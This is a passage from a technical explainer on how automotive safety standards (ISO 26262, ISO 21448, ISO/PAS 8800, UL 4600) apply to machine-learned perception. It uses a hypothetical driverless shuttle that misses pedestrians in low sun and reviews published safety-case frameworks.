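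| Measuring how much of the code the tests cover | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **52** | **13** | **20** | **19** |

Most of the ISO 26262 methods that don't apply to a learned component are rules for writing code. "No recursions" and "no multiple use of variable names", for example, can't be applied to a table of several million weights. Range checks on inputs and outputs work on a network as they do on a program. Fault injection needs adapting, so the tester randomly alters some of the weights instead of corrupting a variable. Tests normally have to reach every statement in the code. For networks, researchers have proposed counting the neurons that a test activates instead.

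A simple count is a poor guide to how much assurance is lost, because a naming convention matters less than an inspection. Salay and Czarnecki therefore also calculated a weighted share of the verification and testing methods that remain usable at each ASIL *a*:

*S*(*a*) = Σ *C*(*m*) × *R*(*m*, *a*) ÷ Σ *R*(*m*, *a*)

*C*(*m*) is 1 if method *m* is still applicable and 0 if not. *R*(*m*, *a*) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. Averaged over the four ASILs, the results are:

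| Condition | Verification | Testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The shuttle's network lacks both a complete specification and an interpretable implementation, and the paper gives no score for that combination. Lacking both can't make more methods usable than lacking one, so the network can score at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. At most about a quarter of the recommended verification methods, by weight, remain usable.

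Salay and Czarnecki propose new requirements to make up for some of the loss. The developer should use machine learning only where a conventional program will not work. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be fully specified and programmed with suitable sensors, while "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot. If a network is necessary, the developer should choose the most interpretable model that can do the job, write requirements for the data, and specify as much of the behaviour as possible.

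Such a partial specification might state that every pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, or that adding snow to a scene must not change the answer. These statements cover an unlimited number of images, whereas a training set covers only those it contains. But they are hard to get right. The earlier study put the height limit at 9 feet, and a stilt walker at a street festival exceeds either limit. A rule that anything with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is a pedestrian also requires someone to specify what an arm looks like in an image.

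These requirements are research proposals and are not part of ISO 26262. A developer can adopt them and explain in the safety case why they replace the methods that do not apply, but an assessor does not have to agree.

### A classifier for wet roads

The argument is easier to make for a simpler learned component. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues from Porsche and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS describe an assurance case for a classifier that uses tyre noise to detect whether the road is dry. Microphones in the wheel housings record the noise, and the car adapts its chassis control to the result.

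In an earlier version, the control system limited how much the classifier could influence the car, so the hazard analysis assigned it only QM. The team then considered relaxing those limits to get more benefit from the classifier. This led to an ASIL B requirement that the classifier must not report "dry" when the road is not dry. The opposite mistake only makes the car more cautious than necessary.

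The learning method represents each class by a prototype, a typical sound pattern in the same form as the processed audio signal. At run time, the classifier adjusts the "dry" prototype to the driving situation, then measures the distance between it and the current sound. It reports "dry" if the distance is small enough and "not dry" otherwise.

Experts could check whether the prototypes resembled real dry and wet roads. Unlike in a neural network, a small change in the sound could not cause a large jump in the result. The engineers could therefore study factors such as tread depth one at a time, and they needed far fewer road tests. Burton and colleagues give processing speed and the variety of sound patterns as their reasons for using machine learning, but they attribute much of the safety argument's strength to the explainable method.

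The method's single "dry" prototype generalised poorly to completely new types of road surface, and the adjustment for the driving situation sometimes moved the prototype closer to the sounds of wet roads. The engineers also tried to list every relevant combination of tyre, road surface and sound path, but found too many to test. They used expert judgement to shorten the list, for example by testing only the largest and smallest tyres, and used road tests to look for anything they had missed.

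They consider their assurance case convincing but recommend that a qualified third party examine it. They also could not decide what statistical performance to require of the classifier, because ISO 26262 gives no figure for software. The paper reports no error rate for the finished classifier, so readers can't judge how well it met its requirement.

Little of this carries over to the shuttle. The tyre-noise classifier can output "not dry" whenever its confidence is low, and the car then drives more cautiously. If the shuttle braked whenever its network's confidence was low, it might hardly move, and sudden stops could injure standing passengers. A few prototypes are also unlikely to represent every way a pedestrian can look. Burton and colleagues expect qualitative arguments about robustness to be harder to make for deep neural networks, which would make the safety case depend more on the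 statistical evidence that their project left open.

### The third edition

The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and a third is in preparation. *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the testing company UL, describes plans to tailor Part 6 to machine learning and extend an annex to cover its configuration. UL did not expect publication before 2027. It was writing at the start of the project, and the drafters may have changed their plans since.

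The 2027 date looks optimistic because progress has been slow. *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, gives October 2024 as the start of work on Part 2, which covers safety management. Part 1, the vocabulary, was still a working draft in March 2026, according to *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, an entry on the project from the Serbian standards institute ISS. A working draft normally has to pass at least one international ballot before publication.

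Some of the material on machine learning may end up in ISO/PAS 8800 instead. ISO's *New work items* (2026) lists a proposal for a new first part of that document, which would contain definitions and concepts for AI safety in road vehicles. Until the third edition of ISO 26262 appears, a developer who applies the standard to a neural network has to decide which Part 6 methods to keep, adapt or replace, and defend each decision in the safety case.

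## Covering performance limits with ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

The shuttle is driving east on a clear autumn morning, with the sun low ahead. A pedestrian steps off the kerb, but the camera network outputs "no pedestrian" in every frame for a second and a half, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian. The camera works and every message reaches the brake controller, so the monitor for missing messages does not trigger. The shuttle has worked as designed, and ISO 26262 offers little help here because it assumes that the function is safe as designed.

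ISO 21448 covers such cases. It appeared as a full standard in June 2022 and applies to every level of driving automation. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These include performance insufficiencies, such as the network's poor performance in low sun, and gaps in the specification, such as a list of road users that leaves out mobility scooters. ISO accepts that one could call them systematic faults, but they need different measures from ISO 26262's.

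The standard breaks such an accident into a chain. Low sun, the triggering condition, activates the performance insufficiency, and the network produces a wrong output, called an output insufficiency. The shuttle then keeps moving, which is hazardous behaviour, and a collision follows if somebody is in its path and can't get away. The developer can intervene at any link. If the shuttle also had a radar that detected pedestrians, for instance, a miss by the network would be hazardous only when the radar missed the same person.

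Some sensor problems are hard to assign to one standard. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts them by root cause, so a firmware crash falls under ISO 26262 and dirt on a radar cover under ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside falls between the two, and a sensor that loses its calibration with age could go under either. Making sure somebody analyses the problem matters more than which standard it is assigned to, because two teams working to different standards can each assume the other has covered it.

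### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios, meaning sequences of events on the road, into four areas. For the shuttle they might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses under an overcast sky and the network detects her | Area 2: a pedestrian crosses against low sun, and engineers know that the network may miss her |
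| **Unknown** | Area 4: a pedestrian crosses in a carnival costume that no engineer thought of, and the network would detect him | Area 3: the network would miss a pedestrian in circumstances that no engineer has thought of |

The effect of low sun belonged to Area 3 until engineers identified it, which moved it to Area 2. It reaches Area 1 once they have made the shuttle handle it safely. According to *EVOLVING LANDSCAPES OF COLLABORATIVE TESTING FOR ADAS & AD*, from ASAM, an association for automotive test standards, the developer has to prove that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and that it is sufficiently unlikely to encounter unknown unsafe ones. Counting the scenarios in each area would not show this, because anyone can split one scenario into a thousand variants. The developer needs to know how often the shuttle will encounter the scenarios.

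The standard organises the work as a loop. Engineers specify the function, identify hazards and set acceptance criteria. They then search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions and judge whether the system's response is acceptable. If it isn't, they modify the function, update the specification and repeat the analysis. Once the known scenarios look acceptable, they evaluate the risk from unknown ones before anyone recommends release. Any new hazardous scenario, including one found in service, restarts the loop.

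Finding Area 3 scenarios takes deliberate exploration. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates scene layouts, runs them in a simulator and flags an Area 3 scenario whenever the navigation system violates a safety boundary. The layouts use a coarse grid of positions, which suits triggering conditions such as clutter, narrow passages and people hidden behind objects. Such a search would be much less likely to find low sun, which changes the image but not the layout.

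A search also can't show how much remains unfound. For that, the developer sets a validation target, a value used to argue that the acceptance criterion is met. ISO's example is an endurance run of a given number of hours without hazardous behaviour. The target depends on where the vehicle will operate, and one criterion may need several targets. A long run on summer afternoons would not expose the shuttle's problem with the autumn sun, so that problem would stay in Area 3.

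### Low sun, from discovery to retest

Suppose test logs show that, when the sun is low, the network stops detecting people on the pavement for up to five frames on one eastbound stretch of the route. (All new figures in this example are invented.) Nobody was in danger, so no incident was reported. Waiting for an incident would have taken a long time. If one critical encounter in 50 happens with low sun ahead, the shuttle has such an encounter only once in 500 operating hours, and the network usually handles it correctly.

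At this stage, low sun is a potential triggering condition. To confirm it, engineers repeatedly pull a dummy across the street, varying the sun's height, its direction, the dummy's clothing and the wetness of the road one at a time. The network fails to detect the dummy in time only when the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon and almost straight ahead. Under those conditions, it fails in one crossing out of 1,000. Low sun alone therefore contributes 1/50 × 1/1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per critical encounter, which is 20 times the shuttle's limit of 10⁻⁶ for all causes.

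ISO 21448 groups the possible remedies into modifying the system, restricting the function, handing over authority and addressing foreseeable misuse. The shuttle has no driver to take over, so the developer tries a modification first and retrains the network with more low-sun images. The failure rate in low sun falls to one in 10,000, but low-sun failures alone still amount to twice the whole limit. The developer then restricts the function. The sun's position is predictable to the minute, so a new timetable keeps the shuttle off the eastbound stretch during the critical period. A few late-running shuttles still enter the stretch during that period.

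| Stage | Share of critical encounters with low sun ahead | Failure rate in those encounters | Contribution to the overall failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any change | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| After retraining | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| After retraining and the new timetable | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Banning driving anywhere on the route at sunrise would have been simpler to write but would have reduced service far more. *When and How Severely* (2026) found a similar effect in tests of how much sensor noise AI driving models tolerate. A single noise limit was needlessly strict in four of six scenarios, so the paper proposes a separate limit for each scenario, combined with a limit on how often severe errors occur.

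The retest needs new crossings, because the network may have learned only the ones in its training set. It also has to cover conditions other than low sun, since retraining may have made the network worse at dusk. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out that ISO 21448 refers to performance targets for system elements without defining them, and that none of the earlier work it reviews examines whether a target met under one condition is also met under another. The shuttle's developer should therefore repeat the full set of tests.

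The new timetable also changes the operating conditions in Context C1 of the GSN diagram, so everything below C1 needs to be reviewed again. Suppose that during the retest an engineer notices that a glass office front on a different street reflects the afternoon sun straight into the camera. The new timetable doesn't prevent this, so the loop starts again with the reflection as a new potential triggering condition.

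### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 names machine learning as a source of functional insufficiencies, but a developer needs more detailed guidance to find out why a network performs poorly when the sun is low. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), supplies some of it. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. The document tailors and extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI, so it covers hardware faults and programming errors as well as wrong outputs from a system without such faults.

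ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to some AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to a model that estimates a battery's charge. That project needed only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, because the system has no complex sensors.

The main clauses would give the shuttle's developer the following work:

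| Clause | Subject | Example for the shuttle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | Safety management and the AI safety lifecycle | Plan repeated rounds of requirements, data work, training and testing |
| 8 | Assurance argument | Connect the limit of 10⁻⁶ to test results and qualitative evidence |
| 9 | AI safety requirements | State at what distance and in what light the network must detect a pedestrian |
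| 10 | Architectural and development measures | Decide whether to add a radar or a check that rejects overexposed images |
| 11 | Data | Look for gaps in the training set, such as too few autumn mornings |
| 12 | Verification and validation | Test the network alone, then the integrated AI system, then the shuttle |
| 13 | Safety analysis | Trace a missed pedestrian back to its root cause |
| 14 | Measures during operation | Collect field data and decide when to retrain |
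| 15 | Confidence in tools | Check that a bug in the training software would not go unnoticed |

The lifecycle follows the V-model but is meant to be repeated several times. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the developer starts the assurance argument along with the safety requirements, before collecting data or training a model. An engineer who has already written the claim about low sun then knows which images to collect, and doesn't have to base the argument on whatever images exist at the end.

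*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) reproduces many of the requirements in ISO/PAS 8800. Each refined safety requirement must trace either to something outside the AI system, such as a vehicle-level requirement or a critical scenario, or to a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. On the shuttle, a minimum detection distance would trace to the stopping distance, and a requirement about exposure would trace to the reason the network misses people against the sun. If the AI system meets a requirement in only part of its input space, the developer must report this to the team responsible for the vehicle, which can then impose a restriction like the new timetable.

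The document also extends the search for causes to the data. In an example from UL, a model fails to detect an animal on the road because nobody specified that the training set should include that kind of animal. The animal is the triggering condition, but the root cause is the gap in the dataset's specification. The developer must therefore define a lifecycle for each dataset, from collection to maintenance, and analyse which gaps could lead to the violation of a safety requirement. Every requirement on the data must be traceable to a safety requirement on the AI system.

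One annex of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, much as Salay and Czarnecki did, and another contains a sample argument for supervised learning. In ISO's draft of August 2024, the sample argument has "assurance claim points", where the safety case's author adds a short argument for why an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence deserves confidence. The shuttle's developer could use one to explain why crossings with a dummy are evidence of how the shuttle will behave around real pedestrians.

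### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open

ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a minimum detection rate. ISO explains that AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on what makes residual risk acceptably low. The document sets out principles for building an argument specific to each project. Every test case for an AI component must have a pass mark, which the developer chooses. Two pedestrian detectors of very different quality could therefore both conform, so an assessor has to judge the reasoning behind each pass mark.

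Hazard analysis is also outside its scope, because ISO leaves it to the vehicle-level standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 therefore assumes somebody has already broken down the vehicle's acceptance criterion into error rates for the AI component. The paper finds that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but need a person ready to take over. The shuttle example needed only one division to reach 10⁻⁶ because it assumes that every late detection leads to a collision. With several sensors, tracking over time and a planner that slows the vehicle under uncertainty, deriving the error rates becomes a research problem.

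ISO/PAS 8800 gives little guidance on particular kinds of model. It concentrates on machine learning and covers the principles of well-understood classes of model, but ISO says it does not go into the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, which the shuttle uses. It gives even less guidance on large language models. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) found only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model pursues what people intend, and considers the existing solutions in both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles.

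ISO is working on some of these gaps. On 7 October 2026 it registered the first two parts of a full ISO 8800 series. Later parts can refine the general requirements for specific methods such as machine learning, according to ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026). A separate technical report, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), has been in preparation since June. A second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July (ISO, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2026). All of this work is at an early stage, so developers will have to use the 2022 and 2024 documents for some time.

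### BSI's stop-sign detector

BSI, the British standards body, published Hawkins's use case in January 2025. It follows a stop-sign detection network through one round of the lifecycle. The stages are similar to those of AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe. The use case leaves out hardware faults and some of the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800.

The vehicle-level analysis limits the number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, although Hawkins doesn't give the limit. Since each sign appears in many frames, engineers consider how many detections the vehicle needs and how far away it must start braking. The resulting safety requirements are that the network must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres, avoid false detections with a probability above 99% per frame, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

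The considerations are right, but Hawkins only asserts that they lead to 95%. Suppose the camera captures 10 frames of each sign. If every frame had an independent 5% chance of failure, the network would miss a sign in all 10 frames about once in 10 trillion signs. But if the network never detects faded signs and detects the rest in every frame, it can miss one sign in 20 completely and still achieve 95%. To connect the frame requirement to missed signs per 1,000 miles, the argument needs evidence about how failures cluster. The requirement on false detections has a similar gap. At the shuttle's 10 frames a second, a 1% error rate would produce 360 false detections an hour, so whether that rate is safe depends on how well the rest of the vehicle filters them out.

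Next, Hawkins combines the three requirements into one figure, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. For a single class, average precision summarises what share of the detector's reports are correct as it finds more of the real signs. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one sufficiently. Hawkins notes that the developer must justify the threshold against all three requirements. The use case does not include that justification, which would be hard to supply. A detector that finds 90% of the signs with no false alarms and never finds the other 10% has an average precision of 0.90. If all the signs were within 80 metres, it would meet the mAP threshold but fail the 95% requirement.

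Another requirement extends the 0.90 to variations in rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. The data requirements follow clearly from this, and a reviewer can check each one, but the results of those checks are less convincing. The vehicle is for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images come from Germany, where traffic keeps to the other side of the road. The team removed irrelevant German signs, but this doesn't add any missing British ones.

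The team must also obtain samples for every viable combination of the listed conditions. These conditions can be combined in 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 ways. With 43 classes of sign, there are 74,304 cases, more than the number of images. Some combinations are not viable, and the team added synthetic images where the data had too little heavy rain, but demonstrating full coverage would require much more detail.

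The team started training from a network previously used in an autonomous truck. Hawkins claims that the two driving situations are similar enough for this to be safe. The claim needs little support because later tests measure the finished network, whatever its origin. The team trained many candidates, chose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms, and recorded this in a log.

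The verification adds more to the argument. People who had no part in development created a separate dataset, with extra images of each condition at its extremes and of difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. They also increased artificial haze step by step to find where the network stops meeting its requirement. The chosen model kept an mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. This result is more useful to the vehicle team than an average over all weather because it puts a limit on the conditions the network can handle.

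Hawkins obtained the haze result with DeepCert, whose original paper covers networks that classify whole images, and he does not explain how the method extends to a detector that must also locate the sign. He also wants the network to perform at least as well in fog as a competent human driver, but reports no comparison with human drivers. He suggests that verification results might lead the team to limit how much fog the vehicle may drive in. The team would first have to establish what visibility in metres corresponds to a haze level of 0.5, and then give the vehicle a way to measure visibility on the road.

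## Building the vehicle-level safety case with UL 4600

ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 each give the shuttle's developer part of an argument, but none is meant to cover everything else that can make a driverless vehicle unsafe, such as a depot that skips camera inspections or a passenger who faints on board. UL 4600 covers the safety case for the vehicle and everything its safety depends on. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's principal contributors, describes UL 4600 as an umbrella for the other standards. Developers may choose which functional safety standard to use with it.

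The non-profit UL Standards & Engagement publishes UL 4600, while a related but separate company, UL, sells assessments. The first edition appeared in April 2020, two years after a self-driving Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is 291 pages long, and the American National Standards Institute's catalogue lists it as the most recent. Koopman, the lead technical contributor, said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that UL 4600 standardizes the safety case, not the product.

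### Clauses, prompts and exclusions

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, followed by a list of "prompt elements", which are things the safety case may need to deal with. Examples include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on a freshly paved black road. Each prompt is graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Developers must address mandatory prompts, must record a reason for leaving out required or highly recommended ones, and can treat recommended ones as optional. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that people see how thick the document is and assume they have to do all of it, when they only have to do what matters for their vehicle.

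A developer can also exclude a troublesome prompt from the operational design domain, but it must then argue that the exclusion is safe. UL (2023) gives the example of a vehicle that does not operate in snow. Its safety case must still cover unforecast snow. The developer might argue that the vehicle can end its trip by stopping in its lane, and that snow is rare enough in the town where it operates that the added risk of these stops is acceptable.

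The shuttle's low-sun timetable is an exclusion of this kind, so low sun has to stay in the safety case. For the few shuttles that run late and enter the eastbound stretch anyway, the developer can cite the estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per critical encounter. The developer also has to consider any risk the timetable creates, such as passengers crowding onto a narrow pavement while they wait for the service to resume.

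### What the safety case has to cover

In UL 4600, "item" means the vehicle together with the infrastructure, services and support processes that affect its safety. For the shuttle, the item includes the depot, the maps and the software that enforces the timetable.

Under the first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the developer must keep a hazard log for the item, though any reasonable method of finding the hazards can be acceptable. The developer also decides what "safe" means. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that an item is safe under UL 4600 if its risk after mitigation is acceptable as the safety case defines it. One highly recommended approach is to add up the risks of the whole item. Suppose the shuttle has 50 hazards and the developer allows each one 10⁻⁷ collisions per operating hour. Each limit looks strict, but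 together they allow 5 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour, or one in 200,000 hours.

For the learned functions, the developer has to consider misleading sensor readings, as well as training data, test data and field reports that are wrong, incomplete or biased. If the people who label the images overlook a pedestrian in a dark doorway, the wrong label can teach the network to ignore such people if it is in the training set, and the same mistake in the test set can hide this failure. Simulators and engineering tools need similar scrutiny. A simulator in which every pedestrian walks at the same speed will not reveal that the network loses track of runners.

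The lifecycle runs from the first data collection to the vehicle's retirement and includes changes in the streets, such as new kinds of vehicle. The people to consider include occupants, pedestrians, maintenance staff and vandals. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of Edge Case Research, which helped draft UL 4600, add emergency responders and data network failures to the list of abnormal conditions. The case also needs safety performance indicators (SPIs), which show during operation whether its assumptions still hold.

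To establish conformance, the development team assesses the technical content of its own safety case, and an independent assessor audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The assessor may be an employee of the developer, although Koopman recommends an outside firm. The assessment report records how far the case conforms without revealing its contents, and the developer doesn't have to tell anyone that the case conforms.

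UL 4600 does not fully cover some risks, so the shuttle's developer needs other standards for them. If a remote operator steers the shuttle around a parked lorry, UL 4600 covers whether the shuttle responds properly to the commands, but not whether driving it remotely is safe. It also excludes battery design and seat belts, and requires little more than a plan for information security.

### The top of the shuttle's safety case

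The diagram for the shuttle so far starts with G1, the claim that the shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian in its path. A vehicle-level case needs a broader claim above it:

| Element | Subject | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal G0 | Top claim | The shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers on the fixed urban route without a driver |
| Context C0 | Item | The vehicle, depot, control room, maps and timetable |
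| Context C1 | ODD | Description of the route and its operating conditions, including the low-sun timetable |
| Context C2 | Criterion | A limit on total residual risk, including 10⁻⁷ pedestrian collisions per operating hour from missed detections, and a limit on the risk to each group of road users |
| Strategy S0 | Division | Argument over sources of risk and the means of controlling them |
| Goal G4 | Hazards | The developer has identified the hazards of the item, and their residual risks together meet C2 |
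| Goal G5 | ODD | The shuttle operates only in the conditions in C1 and reaches a safe state if they cease to hold |
| Goal G6 | Learned functions | Every learned component meets the safety requirements assigned to it |
| Goal G7 | Faults | Malfunctions of hardware and software do not cause unreasonable risk |
| Goal G8 | People | The shuttle remains acceptably safe when passengers, road users and staff make foreseeable mistakes or misuse it |
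| Goal G9 | Operations | The operator runs the service as the safety case assumes |
| Goal G10 | Upkeep | The developer detects when a claim has become false and acts before the risk becomes unacceptable |

C1 moves up from G1 to G0, so it now applies to the entire argument. G1 goes under G4 because it addresses a single hazard. G2, the claim about the camera network, still supports G1 and now also supports G6. GSN allows a goal to support two others, and doing so here shows how much of the case would fail if the network did.

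G4 is probably the hardest of the seven sub-claims to support, because it also has to cover hazards that arise from combinations of conditions the other sub-claims address separately. Suppose a camera fails on the eastbound stretch and the shuttle stops in its lane, as the fault-handling design intends. If the shuttle is running late, the drivers behind it have the low sun in their eyes and may run into it. The team responsible for faults and the team responsible for low sun could each consider their work complete. Somebody has to look for such combinations, and a list of prompts helps only if it gets the two teams to work together.

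As with the assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800, the developer should draft this diagram before it has most of the evidence. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, say that car companies commonly write the argument last, to pull together documents that other work has produced. They argue that collecting the documents that standards require is not enough to produce a sound argument, and want engineers to develop the argument and the system together. In the shuttle's first draft, most goals would carry the hollow diamond for "undeveloped", so the engineers could see what they still had to find out while they could still change the design.

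### From a perception claim to a test report

The December 2019 voting draft of UL 4600 (UL, 2019), which is nearly identical to the first edition, includes a claim that the vehicle's perception provides acceptable functional performance. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the developer must support this claim with at least the false negative and false positive rates, and may add other metrics. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking in the same section, so the developer should check the current wording before using the claim.

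A false negative is a real object that the system misses, and a false positive is a "ghost" that it reports where there is nothing. The claim needs both rates because a network that reported a pedestrian in every frame would never miss anyone but would keep the shuttle from moving.

The developer must first decide what counts as a false negative. Because the limit in G2 is per critical encounter, a false negative should be an encounter in which the network has not detected the pedestrian by the last frame that leaves the shuttle enough time to brake.

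False positives are best measured as unnecessary stops per operating hour, because the danger to passengers comes from the sudden braking. The developer could have the brake controller wait for a second frame to confirm each detection, which would remove many false positives but delay every real detection by a tenth of a second. The definition of a false negative would then have to account for that delay.

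Under G2, the developer can now write sub-claims and name the evidence for each:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What a reviewer might find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test encounters represent the critical encounters on the route | Comparison of the test set with a survey of the route | The survey took place in summer, when nobody carried an umbrella |
| The labels are correct | Second, independent labelling of a sample | Both labellers missed people in the same dark doorway |
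| The developer tested the network that runs on the shuttle | Version records from the test computer and the vehicle | The vehicle uses a compressed copy of the network |
| Both error rates meet their limits, allowing for statistical uncertainty | Test report with results for each group and lighting condition | The report contains too few wheelchair users to support a rate for them |

The last sub-claim is the hardest to support. At 0.1 critical encounters per operating hour, the shuttle would have to run for 10 million hours to have a million of them, so the developer can't measure the rate by driving the route. UL 4600 requires the two rates but sets no value for either.

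### How published frameworks divide the top claim

Uber's self-driving division published a safety case framework in July 2019, before UL 4600 was complete. Aurora acquired the division in 2021 and adopted the framework. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) compares Aurora's framework and Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* with a framework of its own. Wagner and Carlan both work for Edge Case Research, which also reviewed Uber's framework, so their finding that the other two fit neatly into their own calls for some caution.

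| Framework | First division of the argument | Public part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Five claims: the vehicle is proficient in normal operation, is fail-safe, is continuously improved, and is resilient to misuse and unavoidable events; the enterprise is trustworthy | First four levels of the argument, in GSN |
| Waymo | Three layers: the hardware platform, driving behaviour, and deployment and operations | Paper describing the approach |
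| Open Autonomy | Three claims: the organisations are responsible ("Live It Right"), the engineering is rigorous ("Engineer It Right"), and the operation is safe ("Operate It Right") | First nine levels of a template, in GSN |

Waymo's top goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, and it divides the argument by where hazards arise. The other two also give the organisation its own branch. Wagner and Carlan include this branch because a reader who distrusts the developer has little reason to believe the rest of the argument. Their branch rules out two excuses that might tempt a developer of learned components. One is that low targets at launch are acceptable because later updates will fix the bugs. The other is that established practices such as functional safety can be neglected because good practice for machine learning is still immature.

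In the shuttle's draft, G9 covers how the operator runs the service, but no goal covers whether managers would delay the launch after a bad test result. The developer could widen G9 to include the safety management and culture of both companies, with audits and records of past decisions as evidence.

The Open Autonomy framework also links the design to operation through fault trees, which show the combinations of events that lead to a hazard and how often each event should occur. In the shuttle's tree for missed detections, the hazard occurs only when a critical encounter coincides with a detection failure. Under "Operate It Right", the developer checks how often each occurs in service, because a busier street could put the shuttle over its collision budget even if the network performed as before.

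Wagner and Carlan's top claim is about the "autonomous driver", the system that drives, and they note that its safety case has to fit into the vehicle's. If a different company supplies the shuttle's brakes, the two cases must use the same stopping distance. The framework does not yet cover cybersecurity.

The technical specification ISO/TS 5083:2025 concentrates on how to design, verify and validate an automated driving system. In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) recommend using the specification with UL 4600. In their account, UL 4600 provides the claim-based safety case, and the ISO document adds risk criteria, validation metrics and layers of verification. The shuttle's developer could use the ISO document to plan the work behind C2 and G2, then use the UL 4600 prompts to look for omissions.

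Safety arguments are usually inductive, according to Wagner and Carlan, which means that the conclusion can be false even if all the evidence is true. Mudunuri and colleagues describe the safety case in ISO/TS 5083 as proof of acceptable safety for specific features and environments, but "proof" is too strong a word for a vehicle in open traffic.

Outsiders can read much of the guidance. UL 4600 is free to view online after registration, and the Internet Archive hosts the 2019 draft. Evidence about actual vehicles is much scarcer. The Open Autonomy framework is a template, so it contains no test results, and Edge Case Research does not intend to publish its templates for the engineering documents. Aurora has made four levels of its argument public, but they are far above the test reports that would have to support them. Waymo does release crash results, and UL Standards & Engagement cites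 the company's 2025 report of 92% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries than human drivers. Such a comparison depends on the baseline, however, and is little help in judging how sound the safety argument was before release.

### Conformance and safety

A developer can conform to UL 4600 with a weak safety criterion. Suppose the shuttle's developer had set the budget at 10⁻⁵ collisions per operating hour and justified it in a few pages. The network could then miss the pedestrian in one of every 10,000 critical encounters, which is 100 times the present limit. An assessor who checked only completeness and traceability could sign off after finding every topic covered and every claim linked to a report. UL acknowledges that the standard sets neither pass/fail criteria for safety nor an acceptable level of risk. Critics can fairly conclude that conformance shows which topics the developer has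 covered, and that the vehicle may still be dangerous.

In the scope of UL 4600's third edition, UL calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptably complete safety case, and expects design teams to add to the prompts. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) similarly describes the standard as goal-based and explicitly non-prescriptive about the overall design process.

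This reply defends the standard against the charge of promising too much, but it concedes the main point. The standard still helps developers avoid forgetting things, which matters a great deal when a vehicle has no driver to improvise. In the low-sun retest, an engineer noticed by chance that a glass office front reflects the afternoon sun into the camera. A prompt about reflections could have led someone to look for it months earlier. But no prompt could have settled how many missed pedestrians the developer should accept, and a long list may encourage teams to write a paragraph under each heading and consider the subject closed.

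It is hard to tell whether conforming vehicles crash less often, because developers can keep their conformance private and some use UL 4600 only as guidance. Anyone who relies on a claim of conformance should therefore ask which edition the assessor used, who employed the assessor, what the developer excluded from the operational design domain, and how it justified its acceptance criterion.

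## Arguing the safety of the learned component stage by stage

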